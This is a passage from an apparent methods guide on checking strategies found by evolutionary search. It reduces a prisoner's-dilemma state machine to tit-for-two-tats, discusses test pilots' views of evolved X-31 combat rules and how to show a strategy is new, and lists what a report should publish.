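| 6 | Defect | 2 | 6 |

The procedure goes like this:

1. Delete the states that the machine can never reach. No other state leads to state 6, so it goes.
2. Group the remaining states by their moves. States 1, 2, 3 and 5 cooperate, and state 4 defects.
3. Split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same move by the opponent. After a defection, states 2 and 5 lead to the defecting state, but states 1 and 3 lead to cooperating ones. The groups are now {1, 3}, {2, 5} and {4}.
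4. Repeat step 3 until nothing splits. Here, states 1 and 3 now lead to the same groups as each other, and so do states 2 and 5, so the procedure stops.

Each group becomes one state:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (1 and 3) | Cooperate | Calm | Warned |
| Warned (2 and 5) | Cooperate | Calm | Punishing |
| Punishing (4) | Defect | Calm | Punishing |

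The machine defects only when the opponent has defected in both of the last two rounds. This is tit-for-two-tats, a well-known, more forgiving variant of tit-for-tat, though few people would recognise it from the original table.

The reduced machine makes the same moves as the original against every possible opponent. Deleting states because they never came up in testing is riskier. If no test opponent ever defected twice in a row, the machine would never have entered Punishing, and a researcher who removed that state would be left with a machine that always cooperates. An opponent that defects repeatedly could then exploit it without limit.

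Merging is less reliable for other formats. Two states in Masek and colleagues' aircraft machines might have nearly the same thresholds but still behave differently. Some formats can be simplified in another way. Bahçeci and colleagues evolved neural networks with about 27 nodes and 75 connections on average. Each network only generated a table of 20 probabilities, which then controlled the agent, so a reader can study the table instead of the network.

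### What test pilots noticed

Experts can judge whether a strategy makes sense outside the simulator, and they sometimes notice problems that the researchers missed. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) evolved rules for flying the X-31, an experimental fighter that could manoeuvre at angles where an ordinary aircraft would stall. In simulated one-on-one combat, the evolved rules used this ability to beat a conventional fighter. Test pilots evaluated the results favourably but pointed out that the opponent's strategy never changed.

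The researchers responded by letting both aircraft learn. Both sides developed strategies that the researchers considered interesting, but progress became harder to measure because neither side's score has to rise when both improve together. Smith and colleagues discuss this problem, which biologists call the red queen effect. Matches against saved ancestors and held-out opponents partly address it.

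The pilots' approval is good evidence that people who fly such aircraft found the manoeuvres plausible. It is weaker evidence that the manoeuvres would work against a skilled human, as the pilots' objection implies. It also doesn't settle whether the manoeuvres were new. Very few aircraft could fly like the X-31, so a tactic could be unfamiliar simply because few people had been able to try it. Experts can also misjudge whether a tactic works, as the strong poker players did when they dismissed Libratus's huge bets.

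### Evidence that a strategy is new

A claim that a strategy is new needs its own evidence, because a strategy that passes every test of strength may have been known for decades. The easiest place to start is a catalogue of known strategies. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Axelrod library contains well over a hundred, and a program can compare a discovered controller with all of them.

If both controllers are deterministic finite state machines, the researcher can reduce each to its smallest equivalent machine and check whether the two match. Otherwise, the researcher can give both controllers the same sequences of opponent moves and count how often their responses differ. Over all 1,024 possible ten-round sequences, tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats differ in a quarter of their moves, but they never differ against opponents that always cooperate. The test sequences therefore need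 to include unusual situations, and two controllers can match on most moves but still differ in the one response that makes a strategy new.

Most simulations have no such catalogue, so the researcher has to build one from textbooks, earlier papers and handwritten controllers.

A literature search should begin with a plain description of the strategy, because different fields often have different names for the same idea. An aircraft tactic, for example, may appear in work on pursuit games, robotics or animal behaviour. The search is more convincing if somebody outside the project does it and records the databases, search terms and date. Finding nothing does not prove that the strategy is new, because air forces keep some tactics secret and players of a game may have known a trick for years without publishing it. A search may also find nothing because nobody has studied the problem before,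 as Herrmann and Pallez found with bin packing. If a language model wrote the controller, the researcher also has to consider whether the idea came from the model's training data.

Blind ratings by experts can catch some known strategies that were never published. For example, each expert could watch three recordings, one of the discovered strategy and two of known ones, and pick the least familiar. An expert who guesses will pick the discovered strategy a third of the time. If ten experts all guess independently, the chance that seven or more pick it is only 2%.

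The recordings have to differ only in the tactic they show. Evolved aircraft may fly jerkily, and experts might pick out a recording for its jerky flight rather than its tactic. At least one of the known strategies should therefore also come from an evolved controller, such as a stern conversion that the search rediscovered. The experts shouldn't know which recording the researchers are interested in or see each other's answers. It also helps to ask them to name any tactic they recognise, because one expert who can say where the strategy comes from outweighs nine who have never seen it.

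Experts should rate how well the strategy would work separately from how familiar it is. Otherwise, they may mark a bad strategy as unfamiliar because they would never use it, or a good one as familiar because it seems obvious once they have seen it.

### What to publish

A report that claims to have discovered a strategy should include:

- the code or full description of the controller, with its reduced form if it has one
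- the simulator version, the score and every opponent used in the search
- the number of candidates tried, the games each one played and the rule for choosing the winner
- results on fresh seeds, with the number of games and the standard error
- the number of search runs, including failures, and how many found the strategy
- the result of a positive control, and of a simpler method with the same amount of computation
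- results against each held-out opponent, and when the researchers first used those opponents
- the strongest opponent that a new search could find, and how many games that search played
- the range of simulator settings in which the strategy works, and where it stops working
- the effect of removing each important state, sensor or memory, before and after a new search
- recordings of randomly chosen games, including losses, alongside any hand-picked example
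- the catalogue, search terms and date behind a claim of novelty
- the number of experts, what they saw, what they knew beforehand and each of their ratings
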